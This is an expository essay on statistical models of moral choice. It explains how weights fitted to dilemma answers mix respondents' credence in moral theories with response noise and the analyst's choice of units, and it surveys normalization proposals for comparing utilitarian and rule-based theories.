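# What the weights fitted to moral choices measure: credence, response noise and the scaling of moral theories

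## Moral theories, credences and models of noisy choice

Moral choice modelling uses statistical models of decision-making to describe how people choose when the options differ morally. The models come from economics and psychology, where researchers use them to predict which bus route, medical treatment or political candidate someone will pick. In *Models of Moral Decision Making*, Chorus, Liebe and Meyerhoff (2021) complained that their field had neglected moral decisions, and pointed to work on charitable giving, scarce health care and the reception of refugees as a start. They also suggested that the models could give artificial agents a "human-inspired moral compass".

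A typical study presents people with dilemmas in which one option saves more lives and the other avoids breaking a moral rule. Suppose a runaway vehicle will kill five people unless the respondent diverts it onto a path where it will kill one. Diverting it saves four more lives but breaks a rule against killing. An analyst collects a few thousand answers to such dilemmas, fits a model that contains a utilitarian theory and a rule-based theory, and reports that the respondents are "75% rule-based, 25% utilitarian". The percentages look like degrees of belief, and an engineer might well program them into a machine as such. Whether that interpretation is justified depends on how the analyst turned the two theories into numbers and on what the model assumes about people who answer inconsistently.

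### Writing a theory as a utility function

Utilitarianism holds that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being, counting everyone impartially. Deontological, or rule-based, theories set duties and prohibitions that can still apply even when breaking them would have better consequences. To put either kind of theory into a statistical model, the analyst writes it as a utility function, which assigns a number to each option, with higher numbers for options that rank higher on the theory. *Accounting for Context* (Szabo and Modgil, 2026), for instance, represents an ethical theory as a function from actions to real numbers. In the vehicle dilemma, the utilitarian number can be the count of people left alive, 5 for diverting and 1 for refraining. The rule-based number can be minus the count of rules broken, −1 for diverting and 0 for refraining.

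In *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019) used about fifteen million answers from the Moral Machine, an online experiment that asked people which of two groups a driverless car should kill. In their "Utilitarian" model, a group's value is the sum of its members' values, with a separate value for each of twenty types (man, girl, female doctor, dog and so on). Their "Deontological" model instead has one penalty if saving the group requires the car to swerve and another if the group is crossing illegally. *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (2018) used data from the same experiment, broke the characters down into abstract features such as "elderly" or "non-human", and called the fitted weights on those features "moral principles".

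The names in these models are the modellers' own. A strict utilitarian would want a reason, in terms of well-being, for valuing a girl's life above a man's, while the values in the "Utilitarian" model are whichever ones fit the answers best. In the vehicle dilemma, by contrast, the analyst fixes both functions before looking at any choices and estimates only the weights.

Utilitarianism doesn't require that one life count as 1. An analyst could assign 50 and 10 to saving five lives and one life, instead of 5 and 1, and the theory would rank every pair of options as before. Saving four extra lives would still be twice as great an improvement as saving two. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, generalize this to all theories with an interval scale, on which ratios of differences make sense. If a function $CW$ represents such a theory, then so does $k \cdot CW + c$, for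 any positive number $k$ and any number $c$. Celsius and Fahrenheit are related in the same way. The choice of $k$ sets the theory's unit, which is the size of value difference that counts as 1, and the choice of $c$ sets its zero point. Some theories may have a natural zero, in which case $c$ drops out, but $k$ can still be any positive number. Theories that only rank options constrain the numbers even less, since any numbers that preserve the order represent them equally well.

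### Credence and expected choiceworthiness

MacAskill and colleagues wrote for a person who does not know which moral theory is correct and has to act anyway. They describe her state of mind with credences. A credence is a degree of belief, between 0 and 1, that a given moral theory is correct, and her credences across all the theories she considers add up to 1. Choiceworthiness is how good or right an option is according to one moral theory, expressed as a number. Their advice, under conditions discussed below, is to maximize expected choiceworthiness. For each option $A$ she averages the choiceworthiness over the theories, weighting each theory $i$ by her credence $p_i$ in it, and she then chooses the option with the highest result:

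$$EC(A) = \sum_i p_i \, CW_i(A)$$

A respondent has credence 0.75 in the rule-based theory and 0.25 in utilitarianism. Diverting the vehicle scores 0.25 × 5 + 0.75 × (−1) = 0.5 and refraining scores 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0 = 0.25, so she should divert. If the analyst scores each broken rule as −2 instead of −1, the rule-based theory still gives the same verdict in every dilemma and her credences are unchanged, but the score for diverting falls to 1.25 − 1.5 = −0.25, so she should refrain. The recommendation switches when one broken rule counts for as much as four thirds of a life. The choice of zero point does not affect the recommendation, because adding a constant to one theory's numbers changes every option's score by the same amount.

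So to use the formula, we have to say how many lives one broken rule is worth. This is an intertheoretic comparison, a statement of how a difference in value on one theory compares in size with a difference on another. MacAskill and colleagues make these comparisons a condition for maximizing expected choiceworthiness. They argue that the comparisons are often meaningful, and for cases where they are not, they propose a normalization, a rule for setting the units of different theories.

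A sceptic about such comparisons can avoid them by adopting "My Favorite Theory", the principle that a person should follow the theory in which she has the most credence. But the principle implies that the respondent above should refrain however many lives are at stake, and MacAskill and colleagues reject it for this kind of insensitivity. Their example is someone with 51% credence in a theory on which the matter is minor and 49% in one on which it is grave.

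A program can also contain an exchange rate between moral theories that nobody chose on moral grounds. *Towards Theory-based Moral AI* (2023) took its choiceworthiness scores from trained AI models, using a raw numerical score for utilitarianism and the estimated probability that an act is permissible for deontology. Raw scores can differ by any amount, but probabilities can differ by at most 1. If such numbers go into the formula unscaled, the relative stakes of the two theories depend on the models' output formats.

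The word "credence" has a second use in this literature. Szabo and Modgil treat credences as a proxy for the proportion of people in a group who favour each theory, so an even split between deontological and consequentialist evaluation gives 0.5 to each. They add that the number may also express one individual's confidence. But if three quarters of a town are certain of the rule-based theory and the rest are certain of utilitarianism, the proportion favouring the rule-based theory is 0.75, although no individual has a credence of 0.75 in it. It is safer to use "credence" only for one person's degree of belief and to call the proportion a share. MacAskill and colleagues also leave open whether the relevant credences are those a person has or those she ought to have on her evidence, and her choices could be evidence only about the credences she has.

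### Random utility and the softmax rule

Maximizing expected choiceworthiness gives a definite answer to any dilemma, apart from ties, but a person who faces the same dilemma twice may divert the vehicle once and refrain the other time. Choice models represent this variation with random utility, an idea that McFadden (1976), in *Quantal Choice Analysis*, traced to papers the psychologist Thurstone published in 1927. The utility of an option is the sum of a systematic part, which the analyst specifies, and a random part, which varies from one occasion to the next. The person picks the option with the higher total on that occasion.

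McFadden pointed out that the same mathematics fits two different situations. In one, a single person draws a fresh random utility each time she chooses. In the other, each person's utilities are fixed but differ from other people's, and the researcher asks each randomly drawn person a single question. The two situations produce identical choice frequencies.

Under a particular assumption about the random parts (that they are independent and follow what statisticians call an extreme value distribution), the probability of each option takes a simple form. Economists call it the logit formula, and psychologists and computer scientists usually call it the softmax rule. For two options it reads:

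$$P(A) = \frac{e^{\beta U(A)}}{e^{\beta U(A)} + e^{\beta U(B)}}$$

The higher an option's utility, the more likely the person is to choose it, though the choice is never certain. The number $\beta$ that multiplies the utilities is called the inverse temperature. *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data* (Wilson and Collins, 2019) describes its range as 0, where responses are completely random, to infinity, where the person always chooses the option with the highest value. A low $\beta$ therefore means a lot of response noise, which is the variation in choices that the model's utilities do not explain.

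Consider a respondent whose systematic utility is the number of people left alive, with $\beta$ = 0.5. For diverting, the exponent is 0.5 × 5 = 2.5, and $e^{2.5}$ is 12.18. For refraining it is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, and $e^{0.5}$ is 1.65. The probability of diverting is 12.18 / (12.18 + 1.65), or 0.88. Only the difference between the two utilities matters, so a constant added to both drops out here too. With the difference held at 4, changing the inverse temperature gives:

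| Inverse temperature | Inverse temperature × difference | Probability of diverting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 8 | 0.9997 |

All five rows describe someone with the same utility function.

The rule has a known weakness when there are three or more options, though not in two-option dilemmas. It keeps the odds between any two options fixed regardless of what else is on offer. In an example that McFadden discusses, people are evenly split between a pony and a bicycle. If they are also offered a second bicycle in another colour, about half should still choose the pony, but the rule predicts that only a third will.

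### What choices can identify

The formula that Agrawal and colleagues fitted has no inverse temperature, but leaving it out did not make the formula any worse at predicting choices. Bierlaire shows in *Derivation of the logit model* that the scale parameter, his name for the inverse temperature, multiplies every coefficient in the utility function, and the choice probabilities depend only on the products. An inverse temperature of 0.5 with utilities of 5 and 1 gives a probability of 0.88 of choosing the option with the higher utility, and so does an inverse temperature of 0.25 with utilities of 10 and 2. *Correlation and Scale in Mixed Logit Models* (Hess and Train, 2017) explains that, because utility has no units, halving the spread of its random part has the same effect on choices as doubling every coefficient in its systematic part.

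Econometricians call a quantity identified if unlimited data of the given kind would determine its value. In *The Identification Zoo*, Lewbel (2018) frames this as whether a researcher who knew the whole population behind the data would also know the quantity. With infinitely many answers to the vehicle dilemma, the analyst would know that the probability of diverting is 0.88. The natural logarithm of the odds is then 2, so she would also know that the inverse temperature times the utility difference is 2, but she would not know either factor.

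With more dilemmas, she could work out the ratios between utility differences. Suppose that in a second dilemma diverting would leave ten people alive, where in the first it would leave five, and the log odds rise from 2 to 4.5. The utility difference has then grown in the ratio 9 to 4, as a count of survivors implies. Lewbel calls coefficients "identified up to scale" when the data determine them except for a common multiplier.

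Analysts usually set the inverse temperature to 1 by convention. Lewbel considers such a convention harmless if it doesn't change anything the researcher wants to interpret. Predicted choice probabilities are the same under any scale, so a researcher who only wants to predict the next answer can choose any of them. He contrasts this with a study of willingness to pay, in which the researcher reads the systematic utility as a sum of money. An arbitrary scale would give the wrong sum, and the price quoted to each respondent supplies the correct scale.

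A quantity can be identified and still be hard to measure. Wilson and Collins simulated a learner making 1,000 choices between two slot machines, fitted the model to those choices, and repeated this 1,000 times with different settings. The payouts fixed the unit of value, so the inverse temperature had a definite size. Estimates of it matched the true values well between about 1 and 10 and less well outside that range. Very high inverse temperatures are hard to tell apart because they lead to almost the same behaviour.

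An analyst can fit several moral theories at once in two ways. The first is to multiply each theory's utilities by a weight, add the results and put the total through a single softmax rule. Agrawal and colleagues did much the same in a "Hybrid" model that summed their utilitarian and deontological terms. The second is to fit a latent class model, which gives each theory its own softmax rule and estimates what share of the choices, or of the people, belongs to each. Either method can yield "75% rule-based, 25% utilitarian", but the 75% may reflect a mix of the respondents' belief in the rule-based theory, the noise in their answers and the units in which the analyst wrote the two theories.

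## Putting all the theories into one choice rule

Putting a weighted sum of moral theories through a single softmax rule amounts to logistic regression, the standard statistical method for explaining a choice between two options.

### What each coefficient contains

Suppose respondents answer many variants of the runaway vehicle dilemma. For each variant the analyst records $L$, the number of additional people who survive if the respondent diverts the vehicle, and $R$, the number of rules that diverting it breaks. In the original version $L$ is 4 and $R$ is 1. The systematic utility of diverting, minus that of refraining, is then

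$$\Delta U = w_U k_U L - w_R k_R R$$

Here $w_U$ and $w_R$ are the weights on utilitarianism and on the rule-based theory, and they add up to 1. The numbers $k_U$ and $k_R$ are the sizes of one life and one broken rule on a common scale. The softmax rule multiplies the whole difference by the inverse temperature $\beta$, so the log odds of diverting are

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{divert})}{P(\text{refrain})} = c_U L - c_R R, \qquad c_U = \beta w_U k_U, \quad c_R = \beta w_R k_R$$

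The regression estimates the two coefficients, $c_U$ and $c_R$, each of which is the product of an inverse temperature, a weight and a unit. With unlimited answers the analyst would know both products exactly, but she could not work out the weights without first deciding how large a broken rule is compared with a life.

Say the regression gives 0.8 per life and 2.4 per broken rule. In the original dilemma the log odds of diverting are 0.8 × 4 − 2.4 = 0.8, which is a probability of 0.69. Very different respondents would produce these coefficients (the table counts one life as 1):

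| Inverse temperature | Weight on utilitarianism | Weight on the rule-based theory | Size of one broken rule, in lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 1/3 |
| 3.2 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 1.6 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 3 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 12 |

All four answer every dilemma of this kind with the same frequencies. Each is equally likely to divert or not when diverting saves three extra people and breaks one rule, because 2.4 / 0.8 = 3. The analyst can estimate that exchange rate from the choices. To derive a weight of 0.75 from it, she has to assume that one broken rule counts as much on the rule-based theory as one life does on the utilitarian theory. She makes this intertheoretic comparison by entering the two counts without rescaling them.

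### Counting lives in fives

The obvious way to turn the coefficients into percentages is to divide each by their sum. With coefficients of 0.8 for utilitarianism and 2.4 for the rule-based theory, the sum is 3.2, so utilitarianism gets 25% and the rule-based theory gets 75%.

Now suppose the analyst records lives in fives. The four extra survivors in the original dilemma become 0.8 of a five, and the fitted coefficient becomes five times as large, 4.0 per five lives. The log odds are still 4.0 × 0.8 − 2.4 = 0.8, and they are unchanged for every other dilemma too. But the coefficients now sum to 6.4, so utilitarianism's share is 4.0 / 6.4 = 0.625 and the rule-based theory's is 0.375. The same answers now make respondents mostly utilitarian instead of "75% rule-based".

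The two versions make identical predictions, so no measure of fit can favour one over the other. Counting lives in hundreds would raise the utilitarian weight to 0.97, and other units could produce any weight between 0 and 1. The exchange rate is three lives whatever the unit, since 2.4 / 4.0 is 0.6 of a group of five. An analyst who wants a percentage needs an ethical reason for her choice of unit, and she cannot get that reason from the choice data.

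### When the inverse temperature matters

The inverse temperature is less of a problem than the units, because it multiplies both coefficients and so cancels when the analyst divides one by their sum:

$$\frac{c_R}{c_U + c_R} = \frac{w_R k_R}{w_U k_U + w_R k_R}$$

A second group of respondents with the same values but twice as much noise would have coefficients of 0.4 and 1.2, and their weights would still be 0.25 and 0.75. Noise therefore does not necessarily distort the weights in a weighted sum. It makes the estimates less precise, but with enough data the normalized weights are the same. This requires that both theories share a single inverse temperature, which a latent class model does not require, and that the analyst estimates the coefficients freely.

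Sometimes she fixes the inverse temperature in advance and estimates only the weight. Suppose each theory scores the option it favours as 1 better than the other, and the study uses only dilemmas in which the theories disagree. If $w$ is the weight on the rule-based theory, the utility difference in favour of following the rule is $w - (1 - w)$, and the log odds of following it are $\beta(2w - 1)$. Respondents with coefficients of 0.8 and 2.4 have log odds of 2.4 − 0.8 = 1.6 in such a dilemma, so they follow the rule 83% of the time. Solving for the weight gives

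$$w = \frac{1 + 1.6/\beta}{2}$$

| Inverse temperature the analyst fixes | Weight on the rule-based theory |
|---|---|
| 1.6 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.90 |
| 3.2 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.58 |

The same 83% can thus yield a weight of 0.90 or 0.58, depending on the inverse temperature the analyst set beforehand. If the inverse temperature is below 1.6, the formula gives a weight greater than 1. A program that keeps weights between 0 and 1 will then return 1 and fit the data badly. With an inverse temperature of 1, for instance, it can predict at most 73% rule-following.

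Dilemmas in which both theories favour the same option would reveal the mistake. In these, the log odds of choosing that option equal the inverse temperature, whatever the weight. These respondents would have log odds of 3.2 and choose the option 96% of the time, while an analyst who had fixed the inverse temperature at 2 would predict 88%. So a study that includes dilemmas where the theories agree as well as ones where they conflict can estimate the inverse temperature instead of assuming it, though 3.2 is correct only if the scores of plus and minus 1 are correct.

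Researchers who infer an agent's goals from its behaviour face the same problem, and some state openly that they take the inverse temperature as given. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) makes this assumption and proves that a softmax decision-maker's behaviour determines its reward function up to two specified kinds of change, neither of which rescales the function.

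Priors and penalties also stop the inverse temperature from cancelling. A Bayesian analyst starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the coefficients before seeing any data, and many priors make values near zero the most probable. Other analysts penalise large coefficients when fitting the model. Both methods pull the estimates towards zero, but not necessarily all in the same proportion.

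Suppose there are 2,000 answers to a question whose options differ only by one life, and 2,000 to another whose options differ only by one broken rule. The answers exactly match the proportions implied by coefficients of 0.8 and 2.4, which give the rule-based theory a weight of 0.75. With a normal prior on each coefficient, with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1, the most probable coefficients are 0.65 and 1.63, and the weight falls to 0.71. The same prior would give a weight of 0.74 for respondents with the same values but half the inverse temperature, and 0.63 for those with double the inverse temperature.

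Under this prior, even the predictions depend on how the analyst counts lives. If she counts in fives, the coefficient must be five times as large to keep the effect per life the same, and a coefficient that large is very improbable under the prior. The estimated effect per life therefore drops from 0.65 to 0.13, and the predicted probability of diverting in the original dilemma drops from 0.73 to 0.25. The prior in this example is tight for the amount of data, and millions of answers would overwhelm it.

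Comparing unnormalized coefficients between people can also mislead, because their size depends on how noisy each person's answers are. Someone with coefficients of 0.4 for lives and 1.2 for rules may care half as much about both as someone with 0.8 and 2.4, or may care just as much but answer less consistently. Bierlaire points out that a scale parameter still exists even when the data cannot identify it, and that this matters most when someone applies the model in a specific context.

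Reporting probabilities instead of coefficients does not remove the problem, because noise shrinks changes in probability too. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) gave language models 10,000 driverless-car dilemmas that varied nine factors, such as age and legality. It measured how much each factor changed the probability of a choice on average, then computed the distance between a model's nine numbers and the human ones. Suppose one respondent has coefficients of 0.8 for the extra life and 2.4 for the broken rule, and another has 0.4 and 1.2. Moving the extra life from one side to the other, when the sides differ in nothing else, changes the probability by 0.38 for the first respondent and 0.20 for the second. Moving the broken rule changes it by 0.83 and 0.54. The distance between the two respondents is 0.35, although they trade lives against rules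 at the same rate.

### Models fitted to the Moral Machine

Much of the work with weighted sums has used data from the Moral Machine, the online experiment with driverless cars. *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*, by Richard Kim and colleagues, is an early example, and its model has no separate inverse temperature. They coded each outcome by counts, so two old men entered as a 2 and three pedestrians crossing on a red light added a 3 to the "red light" entry. They then used a table of zeros and ones to convert 24 character and situation counts into 18 abstract features, and modeled a respondent's utility for an outcome as the weighted sum of those features.

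A session had only thirteen dilemmas, too few to estimate eighteen weights for one person. Kim and colleagues therefore assumed that each person's weights came from a normal distribution around their group's average, and that the group average had a prior centred on zero. They illustrated the method with 1,287 answers from 99 Danish respondents. To test it, they drew samples of 4 to 128 people from 10,000 respondents, fitted the model to each person's first eight answers, and predicted the remaining five. Accuracy improved steadily as they added respondents, except in a version that treated each person in isolation.

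Individual weights in this model therefore depend heavily on the assumptions about the group. They are also unnormalized, so a person who answers erratically can look like someone with weak principles. Kim and colleagues presented the weights as the values a respondent places on features such as "doctor" or "young", and as a step towards an autonomous vehicle with human moral values. In data from 1,727 American respondents, they also found that people took longer over dilemmas in which the predicted probability of swerving was near one half. This supports the predicted probabilities, which depend only on the products of inverse temperature, weight and unit.

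Later researchers reused the approach with larger groups. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) fitted a vector of 24 weights to each of 137 countries, then simulated how each would vote on 10,000 random dilemmas. Each country chose the outcome with the higher utility. Multiplying all of a country's weights by the same positive number doesn't change its choices, so the inverse temperature doesn't affect the votes. The features' units do affect them, because the simulation drew every feature from the same range, −1 to 1, whatever its range in the original data. If the analysts had fitted the weights with one feature counted in fives, that feature would have had five times the influence on the simulated votes.

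Units can also change when researchers adapt published results. The original Moral Machine analysis reported differences in probability, such as a worldwide advantage of 49 percentage points for sparing the younger person. *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026) describes a version of the country results in which the country with the weakest preference on each attribute scores 0 and the country with the strongest scores 1. The unit for each attribute is then the gap between those two countries. A country could score 1 on both age and social status while caring far more about age.

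### Utilitarian and deontological terms in one sum

The model closest to the example of lives and rules came from Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths, who published two versions of it. In the conference version, *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling* (2019), they analysed 12,478,340 decisions about which of two groups of pedestrians an empty car should spare. A model that gave every character the same value predicted 57.1% of held-out answers correctly. Letting the values differ raised this to 73.2%, and adding penalties for swerving and for crossing illegally raised it to 76.3%. Agrawal and colleagues concluded that a model of this type can "quantify the effects of utilitarian calculations and moral principles".

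In the full study, the deontological terms alone predicted 63.0% of answers, the utilitarian terms alone 71.9%, and the "Hybrid" sum of the two 75.6%. These percentages don't depend on the units of the terms, but they don't show each theory's share of influence on the answers, because the utilitarian model had twenty adjustable values and the deontological model had two, and a different set of dilemmas would have given different accuracies.

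Agrawal and colleagues counted the characters but coded each principle as either present or absent. Three pedestrians crossing illegally therefore counted as one violation, where Kim and colleagues had counted three. The two codings differ by more than a change of unit, because they lead to different predictions as the group grows, and data could show which fits better. "The weight on breaking the law" therefore refers to different quantities in the two studies.

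They then compared the Hybrid with a neural network, which can find patterns nobody specified, and added principles wherever the network predicted better. After four rounds the sum matched the network at 76.8%. Three preregistered experiments then tested effects the procedure had suggested. In one, participants choosing between a human and a dog saved criminals 11% to 28% less often than they saved other people. Such findings are about what people choose, so changing the units would not overturn them.

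The published weights for the final model are much harder to divide between theories. A man has a weight of 0.339 and the crossing signal has 1.115. If we took these two numbers to represent utilitarianism and deontology, the deontological share would be 0.77, or 0.40 if the unit were five men instead of one. This calculation also leaves out many other terms in the model that apply to the same characters and signals. One of them is a preference for the larger group, with a weight of 0.800. Agrawal and colleagues added it as a "deontological" principle, although a utilitarian would also want to save more people.

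The values of the characters also depend on which principles are in the model. In the final version a dog has almost the same weight as a man, 0.333 against 0.339, because a separate principle of saving humans before animals, with a weight of 1.034, accounts for most of the difference. Agrawal and colleagues also ran an analysis without this principle. They started from the Hybrid's features and their combinations and discarded those with no clear effect, which left 181. In this analysis a man has a weight of 0.692 and a dog 0.152, and the accuracy is only about one percentage point lower. The prior was normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1, as in the example above, but there were enough data to move the weight for a girl to 1.291.

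### Comparing violations of moral foundations

Political scientists have applied a related model to moral foundations theory, which holds that moral judgment rests on intuitions about care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. In most earlier studies, people rated how much abstract principles mattered to them, and liberals and conservatives gave quite different ratings. In *Liberals and Conservatives Rely on Very Similar Sets of Foundations*, Blumenau and Lauderdale (2025) instead asked people which of two briefly described wrongs was worse. For example, one pair described a man who lied about his days off work and a man who left his dog out in the rain as a punishment. They used 74 descriptions and collected 9,472 comparisons from 1,598 people in Britain and 14,063 from 2,375 people in the United States.

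They analysed the answers with a version of the Bradley–Terry model, which gives every item a score and makes the log odds of choosing one item over another depend on the difference between their scores. Here the score is the severity of a violation, which is the sum of an average for the foundation and a deviation for the particular act. Violations of care, fairness and sanctity were more severe on average than violations of authority and loyalty. The foundation explained only 38% of the variation in severity in Britain and 31% in the United States.

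Choosing the descriptions for this model has a similar effect to choosing a unit, even though nobody had to count lives or rules. Replacing the mild violations of loyalty with grave ones would raise the average for loyalty without any change in the respondents. Blumenau and Lauderdale acknowledge this and limit their claims about the foundations to the violations they tested. They doubt that anyone could define the full population of violations needed to draw a representative sample.

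Their main finding holds up better because it does not need a common unit. The severities estimated for people on the left and on the right correlated at 0.94 in Britain and 0.91 in the United States, and multiplying all of one group's scores by the same positive number would not change the correlation. In a second experiment, 2,321 Americans compared abstract statements from the usual questionnaire, and the correlation was 0.37. The severity scores also ranged much more widely for concrete acts than for statements, and Blumenau and Lauderdale infer from this that people were more decisive about acts. But the scores alone cannot show whether the acts differed more from one another or the answers contained less noise.

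About a quarter of the British answers and a third of the American ones were that the two acts were about the same. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, argue that standard Bradley–Terry models misrepresent such indecision by reducing all of a person's priorities to one difference in score. With coefficients of 0.8 per life and 2.4 per broken rule, the log odds are zero when three lives stand against one broken rule, when three hundred lives stand against a hundred broken rules, and when nothing is at stake. The model therefore predicts an even split in all three cases and treats the variation in answers as noise, although the respondent may be torn in one case and indifferent in another. Flanigan and Si keep the priorities separate and let people report that they cannot decide. In their simulations, these reports considerably reduced the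 number of questions needed to learn a person's preferences.

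## Choosing the unit of value for each theory

Respondents with coefficients of 0.8 per life and 2.4 per broken rule trade three lives against one broken rule. Suppose that, apart from noise, they maximize expected choiceworthiness, so that the weights behind the coefficients are their credences. This is a large assumption, but it isolates the problem of units. Let $p$ be a respondent's credence in the rule-based theory. Let $k$ be the number of lives whose loss matters as much, on utilitarianism, as one broken rule matters on the rule-based theory. Her choices then tell the analyst only that

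$$\frac{p\,k}{1-p} = 3, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = \frac{3}{3+k}$$

| Lives that one broken rule is worth | Credence in the rule-based theory | Credence in utilitarianism |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 12 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 97 | 0.03 | 0.97 |

We cannot distinguish the person in the first row from the person in the last row by their choices in dilemmas of this kind. The first mostly believes in the rules but regards breaking one as no worse than losing a life, while the other is almost certain of utilitarianism but thinks that if she is wrong about it, killing someone is a moral disaster.

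An analyst who reports one of these rows has made an intertheoretic comparison, even if she only accepted her software's default settings. The comparison is also a claim about the respondents, because only the value of $k$ they use will give their credences. Even if a philosopher proved that a broken rule ought to count for three lives, using that value would give the wrong credences for respondents who counted it as one.

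### Raw counts

Entering both counts without rescaling them sets $k$ to 1, so one broken rule counts for one life and the rule-based theory gets its weight of 0.75. Nothing in either theory supports that rate, but it is easy to see and to change. A reader who thinks a broken rule is worth five lives can put 5 into the formula and get 0.375.

Theories that both measure well-being can still need an exchange rate. Total utilitarianism ranks outcomes by the sum of everyone's well-being, and average utilitarianism ranks them by well-being per person. In a world of eight billion people, one more unit of well-being for one person adds 1 to the total and one eight-billionth to the average. Gustafsson (2022), in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, remarks that treating one unit of the total as equal to one unit of the average would give average utilitarianism almost no influence in most choices,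 and that any other rate seems arbitrary.

*Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* (MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord, 2020) shows that the exchange rate between total and average utilitarianism can determine which theory decides real cases. If the rate is set so that both theories assign the same value to differences between worlds with one inhabitant, total utilitarianism settles almost all real decisions that affect population size, even for someone who thinks average utilitarianism much more likely. If the rate is set using worlds with $10^{100}$ inhabitants, average utilitarianism settles almost all of them.

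### Equal ranges

In 2000 the philosopher Ted Lockhart proposed a rule that does not require anyone to compare lives with rules directly. His "Principle of Equity among Moral Theories" treats the best option in a situation as equally right on every theory, and the worst option as equally wrong. If the best option scores 1 and the worst 0, the formula is

$$CW_i'(A) = \frac{CW_i(A) - \min_i}{\max_i - \min_i}$$

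where the minimum and maximum are theory $i$'s lowest and highest scores among the available options. Multiplying all of a theory's scores by ten changes nothing, so a theory cannot gain influence because a modeller wrote it in large numbers.

In the original vehicle dilemma, diverting scores 1 on utilitarianism and 0 on the rule-based theory, and refraining scores the reverse. An analyst who codes each theory's preferred option as 1 better than the other has adopted Lockhart's principle, perhaps without knowing it. An option's expected score is then the probability that it is right, so in this dilemma the principle gives the same advice as My Favorite Theory, however many lives are at stake. Sepielli (2006), in *Review of Ted Lockhart, Moral Uncertainty and Its Consequences*, objected that the principle treats theories equally even when much more is at stake on one of them.

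Choice data can at least show that people do not follow Lockhart's principle. The respondents in the running example become more willing to divert with every extra life, which the principle would not lead them to do.

Sepielli (2013), in *Moral uncertainty and the principle of equity among moral theories*, added that the principle makes the ranking of two actions depend on what else is available. Suppose a respondent has credence 0.6 in the rule-based theory and 0.4 in utilitarianism. With two options, refraining scores 0.6 and diverting 0.4, so she should refrain. Suppose she then gets a third option, which saves the same five people but breaks three rules instead of one. She has no reason to choose it over diverting, but it triples the range of the rule-based theory, so breaking one rule now lowers an action's score on that theory by only a third of a point. Diverting rises to 0.4 × 1 +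 0.6 × 2/3 = 0.8, while refraining stays at 0.6, so she should divert. Before weighting by credence, one broken rule used to count as much as four lives, and with the third option it counts as much as one and a third.

Sepielli also objected that the principle can recommend a course of action that is worse than another on every theory the person takes seriously. Gustafsson gives a detailed example of the problem. A woman has credence 0.5 in each of two theories. She knows that a new argument is about to raise her credence in one of them (to 0.6, say), but not which. The choice she will face depends on what she learns:

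| The argument favours | Option | Value on the first theory | Value on the second theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first theory | Up | 5 | 1 |
| The first theory | Down | 4 | 4 |
| The second theory | Up | 1 | 5 |
| The second theory | Down | 4 | 4 |

If the theories are given equal ranges and there are only two options, she should follow whichever theory she finds more likely at the time, so she will go up in either case. Suppose the first theory is correct. The probability that the argument favours it is then 0.6, and her plan has an expected value of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4. Going down in both cases would have given her 4. The calculation for the second theory is the same. She can therefore know in advance, without comparing the theories with each other, that her plan is worse whichever theory is correct. Gustafsson gets the same result in a longer example where the stakes don't depend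 on what she learns.

A fixed exchange rate would protect her, because the trouble comes from setting the rate anew in every decision. If she takes the numbers in the table at face value, she goes down both times. If she counts the first theory's units as ten times as large, she goes up in the first case and down in the second, which is better on the first theory than always going down. Gustafsson accepts that any rate works, even an arbitrary one, as long as she uses it throughout.

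### Equal variance

Fixing the range once for all decisions avoids that problem, but it gives enormous influence to any theory that places every act at one extreme or the other, because the range reflects only the extremes. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord imagine Sophie, who has 99% credence in a form of utilitarianism whose scale runs from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives. Her other 1% is in an absolutist theory that divides nearly all acts into forbidden and permitted. A murderer is at the door, and she could save her family by lying. If the two theories have equal ranges, the lie is as wrong on the absolutist theory as forcing ten billion people into lives of agony is on the utilitarian one. She should therefore tell the truth, even if her credence in absolutism were 0.000001%.

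They propose to equalize the variance instead, which depends on how all the options are spread out:

$$CW_i'(A) = \frac{CW_i(A) - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

Here $\mu_i$ is the mean of theory $i$'s scores across the options and $\sigma_i$ is their standard deviation. They defend the formula with a principle of "equal say", which says that theories with equal credence should have equal influence over a person's decisions. One way to make this precise is to measure a theory's influence by its distance from a theory on which all options are equally good, since that theory cannot affect any decision. If each option's score is a coordinate and distance is ordinary straight-line distance, this distance is proportional to the standard deviation. Other measures of distance give other normalizations. Using only the largest coordinate difference gives all theories the same range, and using the sum of the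 absolute differences gives them the same average deviation from the median.

Their second argument borrows from the study of voting. A tiny increase in a person's credence in a theory will occasionally change what she does, and when it does, her new choice is better by that theory's standards. Given certain assumptions about the decisions she may face, equal variance is the only normalization that makes the expected improvement the same for every theory. If only the chance of changing the decision matters, not the size of the improvement, the same reasoning supports equalizing the average absolute difference between two options. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord prefer variance because both arguments support it, though they call their conclusion tentative.

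One might object that we owe fairness to people, not to theories. If a theory implies that little is at stake in a decision, scaling up its numbers misrepresents it. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord take this objection seriously and disagree among themselves about whether equal say has any bearing on how theories actually compare. They offer equal say mainly as a guide to action, either for theories that cannot be compared or to stop one high-stakes theory from deciding everything. But a rule that guides action well may not be a good way to measure someone's credences. Dividing by the standard deviations recovers a respondent's credence only if she gave the theories equal say when she answered, and did so over the same options as the analyst.

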